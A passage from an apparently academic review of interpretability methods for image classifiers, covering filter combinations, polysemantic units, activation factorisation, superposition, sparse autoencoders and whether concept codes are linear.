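Fong and Vedaldi first argue for combinations by counting. AlexNet's conv5 has 256 channels, and Broden alone lists 1,197 concepts. The layer could represent at most 256 concepts if each had its own channel, but there are 32,640 possible pairs of channels if each concept uses a different pair.

The argument works only if the network represents more concepts than it has channels, and a long list of labels doesn't show that it does. Anyone who believes the network represents only a few concepts can't use this argument, because with 256 channels, ten concepts could each have their own.

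Bau and colleagues replaced AlexNet's dense layers with a pooling layer and a single classifying layer, and widened conv5 from 256 to 768 channels. The number of unique detectors rose, while accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the standard network's. One would expect this rise if the original conv5 had too few channels for its concepts. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 channels, added few new detectors. They suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that separating more would not help it classify scenes.

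### Learned combinations against the best filter

The stronger part of Fong and Vedaldi's case is a direct comparison. They took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and the 682 Broden concepts that have pixel labels. For each concept and layer, they learned one weight per filter and predicted where the concept appears with

M(x; w) = σ(Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ]).

Here Aₖ(x) is filter k's response at a position, and Tₖ is the threshold that only the top 0.5 per cent of its responses exceed. The bracket equals 1 if the response passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. The function σ maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1, and the concept counts as present where that value is above ½. Setting all weights but one to zero gives a single-filter detector, so the formula covers both views.

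They also ran a classification test, which requires detecting only whether the concept occurs anywhere in the image. It covered 1,189 concepts and used each channel's average response, with no threshold. The table gives the percentage of concepts for which the learned combination did at least as well as the best single filter on images not used for training.

| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
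|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6 | 87.8 |
| conv2 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| conv3 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| conv4 | 82.3 | 87.9 |
| conv5 | 75.7 | 88.1 |

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because ties count in favour of the combination and a combination can always match the best filter by giving the others zero weight. The size of the improvement is more informative: in networks trained with labels, combinations scored roughly two to four times as high as single filters in segmentation. The improvement was as much as fourfold even for some colours, which one might expect a single filter to capture.

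The segmentation figures fall in deeper layers, but the classification figures do not. Fong and Vedaldi traced the segmentation failures to concepts with few examples, mostly between 10 and 100, and to objects that cover less than 1 per cent of the image on average. Small objects are harder to outline in deep layers because the grid of positions is coarse. In classification at conv5, 103 of the 133 failures had at most 20 positive training examples. A detector with one weight for each of 256 filters can easily fit so few examples by chance and then fail on new images. These failures therefore provide little evidence that the network relies on single filters, even in deeper layers.

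The number of filters a concept needs depends on the kind of concept and the task. Fong and Vedaldi tested this by keeping only the filters with the largest weights at conv5 and training new weights for them. Segmentation performance peaked at 8 filters (3 per cent of the layer) for materials and parts, at 16 for objects and at 128 (half the layer) for colours. Adding more filters reduced performance for materials and parts, which they attribute to less stable training. In classification, performance levelled off by about 50 filters for most categories and at around 15 for scenes.

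### Filters that several concepts share

Fong and Vedaldi also counted how often each filter was the best one for a concept. About 15 per cent of the filters in conv1 were the best for at least 20 concepts in segmentation and at least 30 in classification. Some sharing was inevitable, since there were about 11 concepts per conv1 filter in the segmentation test and 19 in classification. But the sharing was uneven, and in most layers a substantial portion of the filters were not the best for any concept.

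A filter shared by several concepts may still detect one thing. Filter 66 in conv5 responds to sheep, cows and horses, and Fong and Vedaldi interpret it as a detector for the torsos of such animals. Someone who thinks each filter represents one concept could accept this example and say that Broden lacked a label for these torsos.

Other filters are harder to explain this way. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in the penultimate layer of ResNet50. One unit responds strongly to lipstick and wild boars, another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Researchers call such units polysemantic and often explain them with superposition, the idea that a layer represents more concepts than it has channels.

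Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, separate the meanings of such a unit by examining its inputs from the previous layer. Before its activation function, a unit's value is a weighted sum of the previous layer's units plus a bias. For each patch or image that strongly activates the unit, they list how much each earlier unit contributed to this sum, then cluster the lists. If a unit responds to dogs, violins and oceans, each through different earlier units, the lists form three clusters. The researchers then replace the unit with one subunit per cluster and divide the original weights among the subunits, so that the subunits always add up to the original value.

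In several networks, the subunits responded to more coherent sets of images than the original units. This is better evidence of mixing than an odd collection of top images, because it also shows that different kinds of image activate a unit by different routes.

### What the comparison leaves open

Fong and Vedaldi's segmentation test reduces every response to 0 or 1, so a response just above the threshold counts as much as one ten times as strong. The test therefore discards the differences in strength needed to check whether the code is linear.

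Neither test includes a non-linear detector, although the classification test keeps the activation strengths. A weighted combination of filters could therefore beat the best single filter even if the concept occupied a curved region across many channels. Fong and Vedaldi acknowledge that their approach is "limited by its linear nature" and recommend looking for non-linear codes.

Some learned weights may also serve only to cancel other concepts, as the second sensor does in the heartbeat example. Suppose filter A passes its threshold for dogs and violins, and filter B only for violins. With weights of 1 and −2, the sum is 1 for a dog and −1 for a violin, so the combination detects dogs correctly. The detector needs both filters, although a dog activates only one of them.

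### Spread, but unevenly

The two views are easier to reconcile than they seem. Fong and Vedaldi compared each filter's own IoU for a concept with its weight in the learned combination, counting negative weights as zero. IoU and weight were significantly correlated for 47 per cent of concepts at conv1 and 82 per cent at conv5. With 256 filters, a correlation of about 0.16 is enough to be significant at the level they used, so some of these correlations may be weak. But for these concepts, filters that detect the concept well on their own also tend to have larger weights in the combination.

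A researcher who labels a filter "dog" may therefore be right that it contributes a lot to detecting dogs, but would be wrong to assume that it detects most dogs or only dogs. Fong and Vedaldi sorted images of dogs and aeroplanes by how well each method outlined them. The learned combinations of filters gave informative outlines for most of the range, even near the bottom, while the best single filter gave interpretable outlines only towards the top.

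How widely a network spreads its concepts over filters may depend on how it was trained. Networks that learned without labels, for example by predicting the sound that goes with a video frame, scored five to six times as high in segmentation with combinations of filters as with the best single filter. Fong and Vedaldi take this as a sign that such networks spread concepts more widely, which fits Bau and colleagues' finding that they have relatively few object detectors. However, the ratio can also be large because the best single filter scores close to zero.

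### Channels and components compared by people

For methods such as CRAFT, the most relevant comparison is between single channels and the components that a factorisation returns. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues tested this comparison with 481 people in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised 2026). They selected 80 channels in ResNet50 and 80 in VGG16. For each channel, they took the 300 images that activated it most, applied CRAFT to the activations of the whole layer, and chose the one of the ten components that was most often the strongest.

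Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel or component, and nine that did not. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. For ResNet50, participants were right 78.8 per cent of the time with channels and 83.5 per cent with components.

Some trials were too easy. If all the images in one group showed monkeys and none in the other did, a participant could answer without noticing any finer pattern. Colin and colleagues repeated the experiment with contrasting images from the same or related categories, and the gap widened to 76.2 against 85.1 per cent. In VGG16, the same control gave 77.1 against 81.5 per cent. Accuracy with components rose in deeper layers of both networks, but accuracy with channels showed no reliable trend. This roughly agrees with *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with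 a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025), which found that channels in a later block of layers responded to more unrelated things than those in the block before it.

These results favour components, but performance with single channels was still far above chance. The design may have given the components a slight advantage, because each was the most common of ten in its set of images, whereas nobody had selected the channels for coherence. Colin and colleagues add that their control for easy trials was only partly successful, and that they did not test components obtained by factorising the layer's activations on a general set of images.

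They also measured how widely the components themselves are spread. This avoids the problem with reading directions, because NMF components are writing directions. For a component d in a layer with p channels, the measure is

(√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1),

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the entries and ‖d‖₂ is the vector's length. It equals 1 if the component uses a single channel and 0 if it uses all channels equally. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. In a layer of 256 channels, a component spread evenly over 100 of them would score 0.40. Some of this spread may come from the method, however. If ten components have to account for everything in 300 images, one component may merge several concepts and so involve more channels than any of them does alone.

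### Where the question stands

Few researchers still defend the view that each concept has its own filter. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) says that the field has "largely moved past" reading neurons directly, but argues that this still has advantages. A single unit is part of the network, so researchers can remove it to see what it does, and they don't have to train a second model that might introduce its own errors.

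The rotation test shows that channels match concepts better than random directions do, but not that they are the best directions available. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) searches for a rotation after which only a few of the new channels pass their thresholds at any position, and reports that this yields interpretable directions in several convolutional networks. But the choice of directions matters. In their overview of eight methods, Bağcı and colleagues mark only PCA as failing to produce more coherent units than the originals.

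Much of the recent work concerns transformers, where the evidence is harder to interpret. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) describe existing results as inconclusive on whether the components of sparse autoencoders are more interpretable than single neurons. In their own experiments on three vision transformers, the usual measures of interpretability did not correlate with one another or with a new score that they had checked in a user study. Whether learned directions appear more interpretable than single units can therefore depend on which measure researchers choose.

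## How many components are needed

The researcher chooses the number of components, k, in a factorisation, so a small k is evidence about the network only if it is enough for some purpose. Two tests of this give rather different impressions: whether the network still makes the same predictions when the approximation WM replaces its activations, and how much of the activations WM reproduces.

### Predictions with 5 to 50 components

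Zhang and colleagues tested predictions on two ResNet50 networks, one trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and one on 200 kinds of bird. For every class, they ran ICE on the last convolutional layer with 5 to 50 components, in steps of 5.

They measured fidelity in two ways. One measure is the share of images for which the original network F and the approximate network F̂, which uses the rebuilt activations, predict the same label. The other is the relative error of the scores,

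Σ|F(i) − F̂(i)| / Σ|F(i)|,

where F(i) is the score that image i receives for its true class. If a score of 10 becomes 9, the relative error is 0.1, even if the label stays the same.

Fidelity improved on both measures with more components. PCA did best and k-means worst. NMF was close to PCA with few components but fell further behind as more were added. With 30 or more components per class, classifying with the approximate network lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 per cent for both PCA and NMF. The original networks had accuracies of about 76 per cent on ImageNet and 84 per cent on birds. Thirty components are only 1.5 per cent of the layer's 2,048 channels, so this is good evidence that a few directions per class contain most of the information the classifier uses.

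The test is somewhat easier than it sounds, because Zhang and colleagues considered only the top five classes as candidates and fitted each set of components to a single class. The test also doesn't identify the right number of concepts. In their study with people, they used ten components per class and showed participants the five with the largest weights. For the ImageNet network, participants matched a highlighted image region to the correct component 74 per cent of the time with NMF, 66 per cent with k-means and 38 per cent with PCA, even though PCA preserved the predictions best. Guessing would give 20 per cent.

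### How much of the activations the components rebuild

In their 2023 comparison of the three methods, Fel and colleagues measured how much of the activations is missing. They factorised the last layer of three convolutional networks for ten ImageNet classes, using 16,000 images per class. (Most of these were presumably crops, since ImageNet has far fewer photographs per class.)

| Network | Method | Relative error | Sparsity | Stability | Distribution gap | Distance to real activations |
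|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | PCA | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 2.44 |
| EfficientNetV2 | NMF | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 1.98 |
| EfficientNetV2 | k-means | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 1.76 |
| ResNet50 | PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| ResNet50 | NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| ResNet50 | k-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| MobileNetV2 | PCA | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
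| MobileNetV2 | NMF | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| MobileNetV2 | k-means | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

Sparsity is the share of the amounts in W that are zero, and higher is better. In all the other columns, lower is better. Stability measures how much the components change when the method runs on different subsets of the images. The last two columns compare the rebuilt activations with the real ones, the first as whole distributions and the second vector by vector.

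The table does not list the number of components, but it can be worked out from the k-means rows. K-means gives each activation vector one non-zero amount out of k, so the share of zeros is 1 − 1/k. A share of 0.95 means k was 20, or within one or two of that because of rounding. If NMF also used 20 components, its sparsity of 0.44 on ResNet50 means about 11 of them were active at once.

The error column's original label, "relative ℓ₂", normally means the unsquared ratio ‖A − WM‖/‖A‖. Squaring it gives the share of the activations' squared length that the components fail to rebuild. For NMF on ResNet50, 0.57² is about 0.32, so 20 components rebuild about 68 per cent. The same calculation gives 71 per cent for PCA and 56 per cent for k-means. If the published figures were already squared, NMF's share would be 43 per cent.

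Even 68 per cent may overstate the fit, because after a ReLU the mean alone can account for much of the squared length. The four patches in the eye and fur table, (2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 2), (2, 2, 2) and (0, 0, 0), have squared lengths of 5, 5, 12 and 0, for a total of 22. Replacing every patch with the mean, (1, 1, 1), leaves a squared error of 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 10. The mean therefore accounts for 55 per cent of the squared length without distinguishing any patch from another.

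### Why the predictions survive

A network can keep most of its accuracy with a third or more of its activations missing because not all of the missing part affects the class scores. At ResNet50's last layer, the leftover U affects a class score only through the term GAP(U)W. Errors in opposite directions at different positions cancel in the average, and the remaining error changes the score only to the extent that it lies along the class's weights.

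For example, take the class weights (1, 0, 2) and the constant −1 from the earlier example, and suppose a factorisation rebuilds (2, 2, 2) as (2, 0, 2). The rebuilt vector loses a third of the squared length, but the score is still 2 + 4 − 1 = 5 because the classifier gives channel two no weight.

In a full-sized network, such harmless errors can lie in many directions. The network predicts the class with the highest score, so its prediction depends only on the differences between scores. With 1,000 classes, these differences depend on at most 999 independent directions of the averaged activation vector. In ResNet50 that vector has 2,048 entries, so there are at least 1,049 independent directions in which an error of any size changes no prediction.

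How much of the variance in the activations must be preserved depends on the task. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) rounded the activations of DINOv3, a transformer trained without labels, more and more coarsely. Classification and segmentation barely suffered until the rounded activations explained only about 80 per cent of the original variance. Depth estimation needed about 90 per cent to keep 95 per cent of its accuracy. Judging how far away an object is may therefore require information that isn't needed to name it.

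Minimising the total squared error also favours common concepts over rare ones. Suppose fur has a strength of 1 in every image of a dog class, and a lead has a strength of 3 in 2 per cent of them, with perpendicular writing directions of length one. Leaving out the fur adds 1 to the average squared error, while leaving out the lead adds only 0.02 × 3² = 0.18. A factorisation with one component would keep the fur, although the lead changes the activations more wherever it appears. With a small k, the factorisation thus tends to return the most common concepts of a class, even if the network represents many others.

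### Few per class, many in the whole network

These numbers are for one class at a time. Across all of ImageNet's classes, ten components per class make 10,000, and 30 per class would make 30,000. Many may be repeats, since many dog breeds have similar fur and both buses and bicycles have wheels. Each distinct direction would have to occur about five times on average to bring 10,000 down to the number of channels.

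But even 10,000 distinct directions would not show that the layer needs more components than channels. If the only aim is to reproduce a layer's activations, one component per channel is always enough. Let M have one row per channel, with a 1 for that channel and zeros elsewhere, and let W be A itself. Then WM = A, and since no entry is negative, this is a valid NMF whose components are the channels. Reconstruction error therefore cannot prove that a layer represents more concepts than it has channels.

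A larger dictionary becomes useful when each activation vector can use only a few of its components. ICE imposes this limit indirectly, because an image's class determines which ten of the 10,000 components are available. This makes ICE close to the view that supposedly opposes the assumption, in which each image uses a small part of a large dictionary.

### Superposition

Superposition, the rival view, fits more concepts than channels into a layer by making their directions almost, but not exactly, perpendicular. Its current form comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, who note that others had speculated about the idea before. They trained very small networks to compress a list of concept strengths f into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

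x = Ef, f′ = ReLU(Eᵀx + b).

Each column of E is the writing direction of one concept, and the network also uses it to read the concept back.

With five concepts and two dimensions, the number of concepts the network stored depended on how often they occurred. When they were always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three, much as PCA might. When each concept was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a regular pentagon.

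In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart (cosine 0.31) and the others are 144° apart (cosine −0.81). Suppose the directions have a squared length of 1.45 and the bias is −0.45. If one concept is present with strength 1, its output is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. The outputs for its two neighbours are 0.31 × 1.45 − 0.45 = 0, and the ReLU turns the negative values for the remaining two into 0. Two dimensions can therefore represent five concepts without error when only one is present at a time.

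This works only when one concept is present at a time. If two concepts that are not neighbours are both present with strength 1, each has a readout of (1 − 0.81) × 1.45 − 0.45, which is negative, so neither is detected. The concept between them has a readout of about 0.45 even though it is absent. This kind of error is called interference.

Interference matters less when concepts are rare. If each of the five concepts appears independently in 10 per cent of inputs, then 20 per cent of the inputs with any concept have at least two. If each appears in only 1 per cent, the figure falls to 2 per cent.

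### Why many directions fit

A layer with 2,048 channels has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than a two-dimensional space. The squared dot products of a unit vector with the 2,048 axes add up to 1, so they average 1/2,048. A typical dot product is therefore about 1/√2,048, or 0.02, as it is for two random unit vectors. Among 10,000 random directions, which form about 50 million pairs, even the closest pair would typically have a cosine of only about 0.12, an angle of 83°. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

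Non-negative components are more constrained, because two of them are perpendicular only if they share no channel. But 2,048 channels still have room for more than 10,000 components if each uses 20 channels equally and no two share more than one channel. The cosine between any two components is then at most 1/20.

Small overlaps add up when many concepts are present together. With random directions, K other concepts of strength 1 produce an error of about √(K/2,048) in the reading of an absent concept. For ten concepts the error is about 0.07, which a small negative bias can remove. For 1,000 it is about 0.7, which is hard to distinguish from the reading of a concept that is present. A layer can therefore represent very many concepts in total if only a few occur in any one patch.

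Compressed sensing, a field of mathematics, supports the same idea. One generally cannot recover a list of numbers from fewer measurements than it has entries, but often can if most entries are zero. Superposition also relies on this sparsity to get around the limit that Uselis and colleagues proved for concepts that combine freely. Many combinations of concepts would be unreadable, but the network may rarely encounter them.

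These arguments show that superposition is possible and sometimes worthwhile, but they don't show that trained image classifiers use it. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) ran a similar experiment with 20 dimensions and up to 160 concepts. When there were more concepts, they didn't have to be as rare for superposition to dominate. Insufficient training also produced a false sign of superposition. With 20 concepts in 20 dimensions, every concept could have had its own direction, but at 99 per cent sparsity about 82 per cent of them still seemed to be in superposition.

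If superposition occurs, it makes a network's weights harder to interpret, because a connection that serves one concept also affects other concepts with overlapping directions. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls this a central issue for explaining a model's behaviour in general rather than on one example.

### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

Researchers look for superposition in a trained network by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with more components than the layer has channels. Some SAEs limit how many components can be active at once, and others penalise large total activation.

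In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied SAEs to five early layers of InceptionV1, a convolutional network whose individual filters researchers had already studied in detail. The dictionaries had two to eight times as many features as there were channels to describe. In the two deepest of these layers, InceptionV1 divides its filters by size into parallel branches, and Gorton used only one branch from each layer.

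The best-known filters in this network detect curves, each over its own range of orientations. Some orientations had no filter, and the SAE found additional curve detectors that filled several of these gaps. It also split up filters that respond to a mix of features. For example, it split one filter that responds to edges with fur on one side into a general edge detector and a detector for furry edges.

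Another filter responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE divided it mainly into three components, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that this last component was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty. In these, the component for both orientations was weaker and the other two were stronger, which supports that suspicion. The result also shows that the list of components depends on the penalty.

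Gorton presents these results as examples from a very early study, not a systematic survey. In later SAEs trained on all branches together, many components were spread across branches, so an SAE trained on a single branch captures only part of them.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied five later layers, using 16 times as many components as inputs and allowing 32 to be active at once. The components included animals facing left or right, animal body parts and particular kinds of dog. Bozoukov trained the autoencoders only on the ten longest activation vectors from each image, which mostly excludes backgrounds. Bozoukov chose the 16 and the 32 in advance, so the study shows that a large set of components can contain recognisable concepts, but not how many concepts the network has.

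### Archetypal SAE

Another weakness of ordinary SAEs is that retraining them from different random starting values often produces a substantially different dictionary. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) reduce this problem in *Archetypal SAE* by requiring every component to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, or in practice of 32,000 cluster centres. A relaxed version, RA-SAE, allows small departures from these averages. They tested two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, and three transformers, DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT.

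Their most detailed comparison of reconstruction used DINOv2, a transformer. With 2,000 components, 90 per cent of them inactive at a time, a standard SAE explained 89.5 per cent of the variance and RA-SAE 89.3 per cent. Semi-NMF, a variant of NMF whose components may have negative entries, explained 67.4 per cent. The standard SAE's dictionary had an effective rank of 372, so its 2,000 components mostly used about 370 dimensions.

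For convolutional networks, the most useful results compare dictionaries of different sizes. For each class, Fel and colleagues took the component closest to the final classifier's weights for that class. The table gives the average match, where 1 is perfect. The dictionary sizes are rounded, and RA-SAE is the version with the most freedom to depart from the averages.

| Network | Method | 512 components | 2,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 |
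|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (convolutional) | Standard SAE | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| ResNet50 (convolutional) | RA-SAE | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| ConvNeXt (convolutional) | Standard SAE | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| ConvNeXt (convolutional) | RA-SAE | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| ViT (transformer) | Standard SAE | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| ViT (transformer) | RA-SAE | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

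Giving RA-SAE more than 60 times as many components barely raised its score on ResNet50 but raised it almost fivefold on ConvNeXt. The number of components needed therefore varies even among convolutional networks, and on ResNet50 the choice of method mattered more than the size of the dictionary. However, the score measures matches to whole classes, so a small dictionary that matches "dog" well may still lack a component for ears.

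In another experiment, the researchers made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and gave each dictionary as many components as there were objects in the set. For each object, they looked for the component and threshold that best indicated whether it was present. On ResNet50, the Archetypal SAE averaged 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 82 per cent for a standard SAE and 83 per cent for PCA. The gap is larger than it looks, because always answering "absent" would be right 56 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the size of the set. A small dictionary can evidently be enough when the images contain only a few kinds of object.

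### Different ways of counting

There may be no dictionary size at which new concepts stop appearing. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, compare the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. They tested this on a small, non-convolutional network with 64 hidden neurons and a task that limits the number of meaningful concepts. With a moderate sparsity penalty, the concept count levelled off as the dictionary grew, but with a weak one it kept rising because the SAE divided single concepts into finer and finer ones.

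Their count gives less weight to components that are rarely or weakly active. If pᵢ is component i's share of all activity, the number of "effective features" is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Four equally active components count as 4, but if their shares of the activity are 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent, they count as about 2.6. By this measure, a layer could have 1,000 recognisable components but only 50 effective features. The measure suits questions about capacity, but a rare concept adds almost nothing to the count, even if it decides the prediction whenever it appears.

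Bereska and colleagues also found that the number of effective features depends on training. They trained several kinds of network, including convolutional ones, to resist deliberately misleading images. This training as much as doubled the number of effective features in two-class tasks and reduced it by up to 60 per cent in ten-class tasks, although wide networks could gain features even with ten classes. They recommend comparing networks measured with the same settings, because the absolute counts depend on the sparse autoencoder used.

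Rocchi and colleagues suggest using human labels to choose an SAE's sparsity and dictionary size. They report a "sweet spot" at which SAEs best recover labelled concepts. This gives researchers a reason to prefer one dictionary over another, but it optimises for concepts that people thought to label.

The count also depends on what is treated as a single concept. InceptionV1 has many curve detectors, each covering a narrow range of orientations. *Structuring Sparsity* allowed a concept to occupy a block of up to 16 directions, and one block covered curves of every orientation. The paper concludes that the large number of curve components comes from the SAE rather than the network. One can describe the same activations as many curve concepts or as one curve concept with an orientation. On DINOv3, the blocks used two to four dimensions on average, even when they had room for 16.

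### Whether the two views conflict

The two views largely count different things. In ICE, "few" refers to the number of components that describe one class well enough to preserve its score. Superposition concerns the total number of concepts in a layer, and it also requires that few of them occur together. Both views can be true of the same ResNet50. If Mikriukov and colleagues' "few relevant concepts" means the concepts relevant to one class, superposition doesn't contradict it. If it means everything the layer represents, the InceptionV1 results count against it, even if ten or 30 components per class give a good fit.

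Researchers still disagree about what a small factorisation leaves out. The missing third or more of ResNet50's activations could be variation that corresponds to no concept, or could contain many concepts that are each too rare to get their own component. One could test this by training a single large dictionary on images from all classes, counting how many of its components occur in photographs of one class, and removing the rare ones to see whether predictions change for the images that contain them.

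## Whether the code is linear

A factorisation rebuilds every activation vector as a weighted sum, whether or not the network composes its activations that way. Critics of the linear view argue that training does not encourage the network to do so. ImageNet has labels for classes such as "zebra" but none for stripes, so the network could scatter striped animals across unrelated parts of activation space without necessarily changing the loss.

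### Four animals on a square

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, illustrate the objection with four classes: tiger, zebra, lion and cow. Because the final classifier is linear, successful training has to make the four classes separable by flat boundaries, but it doesn't have to make the striped animals separable from the plain ones by a flat boundary.

Suppose the layer before the classifier has two channels and puts the animals at the corners of a square. The table gives two ways of doing this.

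| Animal | Striped animals opposite | Additive code |
|---|---|---|
| Lion | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Tiger | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Cow | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Zebra | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

In both layouts, a straight line can cut off any one corner, so the network can classify all four animals correctly. But when the striped animals are at opposite corners, no line separates them from the plain ones. The point (½, ½) is halfway between tiger and zebra and also halfway between lion and cow. A linear detector's value at a midpoint is the average of its values at the two ends. A detector that was positive for both striped animals and negative for both plain ones would therefore have to be both positive and negative at (½, ½), which is impossible.

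The additive code swaps only the codes for the lion and the tiger. Hooves now add (1, 0) and stripes add (0, 1), and a zebra gets both. The second channel therefore measures stripes, so a line at ½ on that channel separates striped animals from plain ones.

The two layouts differ in how stripes change the activation. In the additive code, going from lion to tiger adds (0, 1), and so does going from cow to zebra. In the other layout, going from lion to tiger adds (0, −1), but going from cow to zebra adds (0, 1). Because these changes are in opposite directions, no single component can represent stripes.

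The classification task doesn't favor either layout. Whichever animal is opposite the tiger, no line can separate those two from the rest. If the lion is opposite the tiger, for instance, a linear detector can find stripes but not hooves.

### What training requires

The square is a special case because its four classes lie in a plane. If one corner moves out of the plane, the four points form a tetrahedron, and a flat boundary can separate any two of them from the other two. More generally, if n points span n − 1 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any group of them from the rest. ImageNet's 1,000 classes need 999 dimensions for this, and the last layer of ResNet50 has 2,048. If the images of each class cluster tightly enough around such points, a linear classifier can detect any property that a whole class shares.

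Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, also expects linear separation to work in most cases, because models usually have more parameters than their task needs. In a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, the ten digits were linearly separable in a 64-dimensional layer. This is an easy test, because the digits were also the classes the network was trained to distinguish.

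This weakens the four-animal objection for wide layers, but it also weakens the evidence for a linear code. A flat boundary also exists for "tiger or cow", which is not a concept. A linear detector for stripes can therefore succeed because the network has separated the species, even if the network represents nothing that tigers and zebras have in common. This shows that two assumptions, which Walker separates, are different. One is that a flat boundary can separate the activations, and the other is that one vector can capture most of a concept's meaning.

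*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) defends linearity at the last layer on the grounds that only pooling and a weighted sum follow it, so the rest of the network can use only linearly separable concepts. Earlier layers could still encode other concepts there that the classifier doesn't use. For example, if four species lie at the corners of a square, with the striped ones at opposite corners, the classifier can identify all four without separating striped from unstriped animals. The argument doesn't apply to earlier layers, because the convolutions and ReLUs that follow them can respond to curved structures.

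The theorems about trained classifiers support additivity more strongly. Reizinger and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about images and training, the activations are a linear transformation of the hidden factors behind the images. If adding stripes changes the hidden factors by the same step for a lion as for a cow, it must also change the activations by the same step for both, because linear transformations preserve equal steps. This rules out the layout with striped animals opposite.

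Uselis and colleagues derive additivity from the need to handle new combinations of concepts. In the square example, a linear stripes detector is trained on lions, tigers and cows, with its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. If the code is additive, the boundary runs where the second channel equals ½, so the detector correctly classifies a zebra at (1, 1) as striped although it has never seen one. If the striped animals are at opposite corners of the square, the boundary runs where the two channels sum to ½, and the detector wrongly groups the zebra with the lion and the cow.

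An additive code is useful to a network that must handle new combinations of familiar concepts. A classifier with a fixed list of classes is trained on images of zebras, so it can learn a separate representation for them. It does not need an additive code to fit the training images, although learning one stripes detector for two striped species may be easier than learning a separate one for each.

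### Additive codes that a linear detector cannot read

A code may be additive even if a linear detector fails. Suppose a layer has only one channel, to which stripes add 1 and hooves add 2. The lion then has the value 0, the tiger 1, the cow 2 and the zebra 3, so no single threshold separates the striped animals from the plain ones, though a nonlinear detector can.

Sometimes no detector works. Take three concepts with writing directions 120 degrees apart in a plane:

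(1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2).

These add up to (0, 0). A patch that contains all three at equal strength therefore has the same activation vector as a patch that contains none, and no detector, linear or otherwise, can tell them apart. (Adding a constant 1 to both channels would make every value non-negative, as after a ReLU, without changing this.)

Both examples have more concepts than channels, as in superposition. If no writing direction is a weighted sum of the others, as with the eye and fur vectors, each concept has a reading direction that recovers its exact amount. If a linear detector fails even with unlimited clean data, either the code is not additive or some writing direction is a weighted sum of the others. A nonlinear detector may then succeed, but its success doesn't show which of the two caused the failure.

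### Regions instead of directions

Crabbé and van der Schaar propose describing a concept by a region of the activation space. They assume only that examples with the concept and examples without it form separate clusters, of which each group may have several. To measure how close two activation vectors h and h′ are, they use a kernel such as

κ(h, h′) = exp(−γ‖h − h′‖²),

which is 1 when the vectors coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The "concept density" at a point is its average closeness to the examples with the concept minus its average closeness to those without it.

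This works on the square with the striped animals at opposite corners. With γ = 1, the tiger's closeness to itself is 1, to the zebra 0.14, and to both the lion and the cow 0.37. Its density is therefore (1 + 0.14)/2 − 0.37 = 0.20, and the lion's is −0.20. In practice, Crabbé and van der Schaar train a support vector classifier with such a kernel, whose boundary depends on only some of the examples.

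They compared the kernel classifier with a linear one on three convolutional networks. One had two convolutional layers and recognised handwritten digits, another had three and separated normal from abnormal heartbeats, and the third was an Inception v3 trained to recognise 200 bird species. The concepts included loops in digits, types of abnormal heartbeat and the colours of birds' wings. For each concept and layer, the classifiers were trained on 200 examples with the concept and 200 without, then tested on 100 new ones. The kernel classifier was substantially more accurate overall, especially in the deeper layers.

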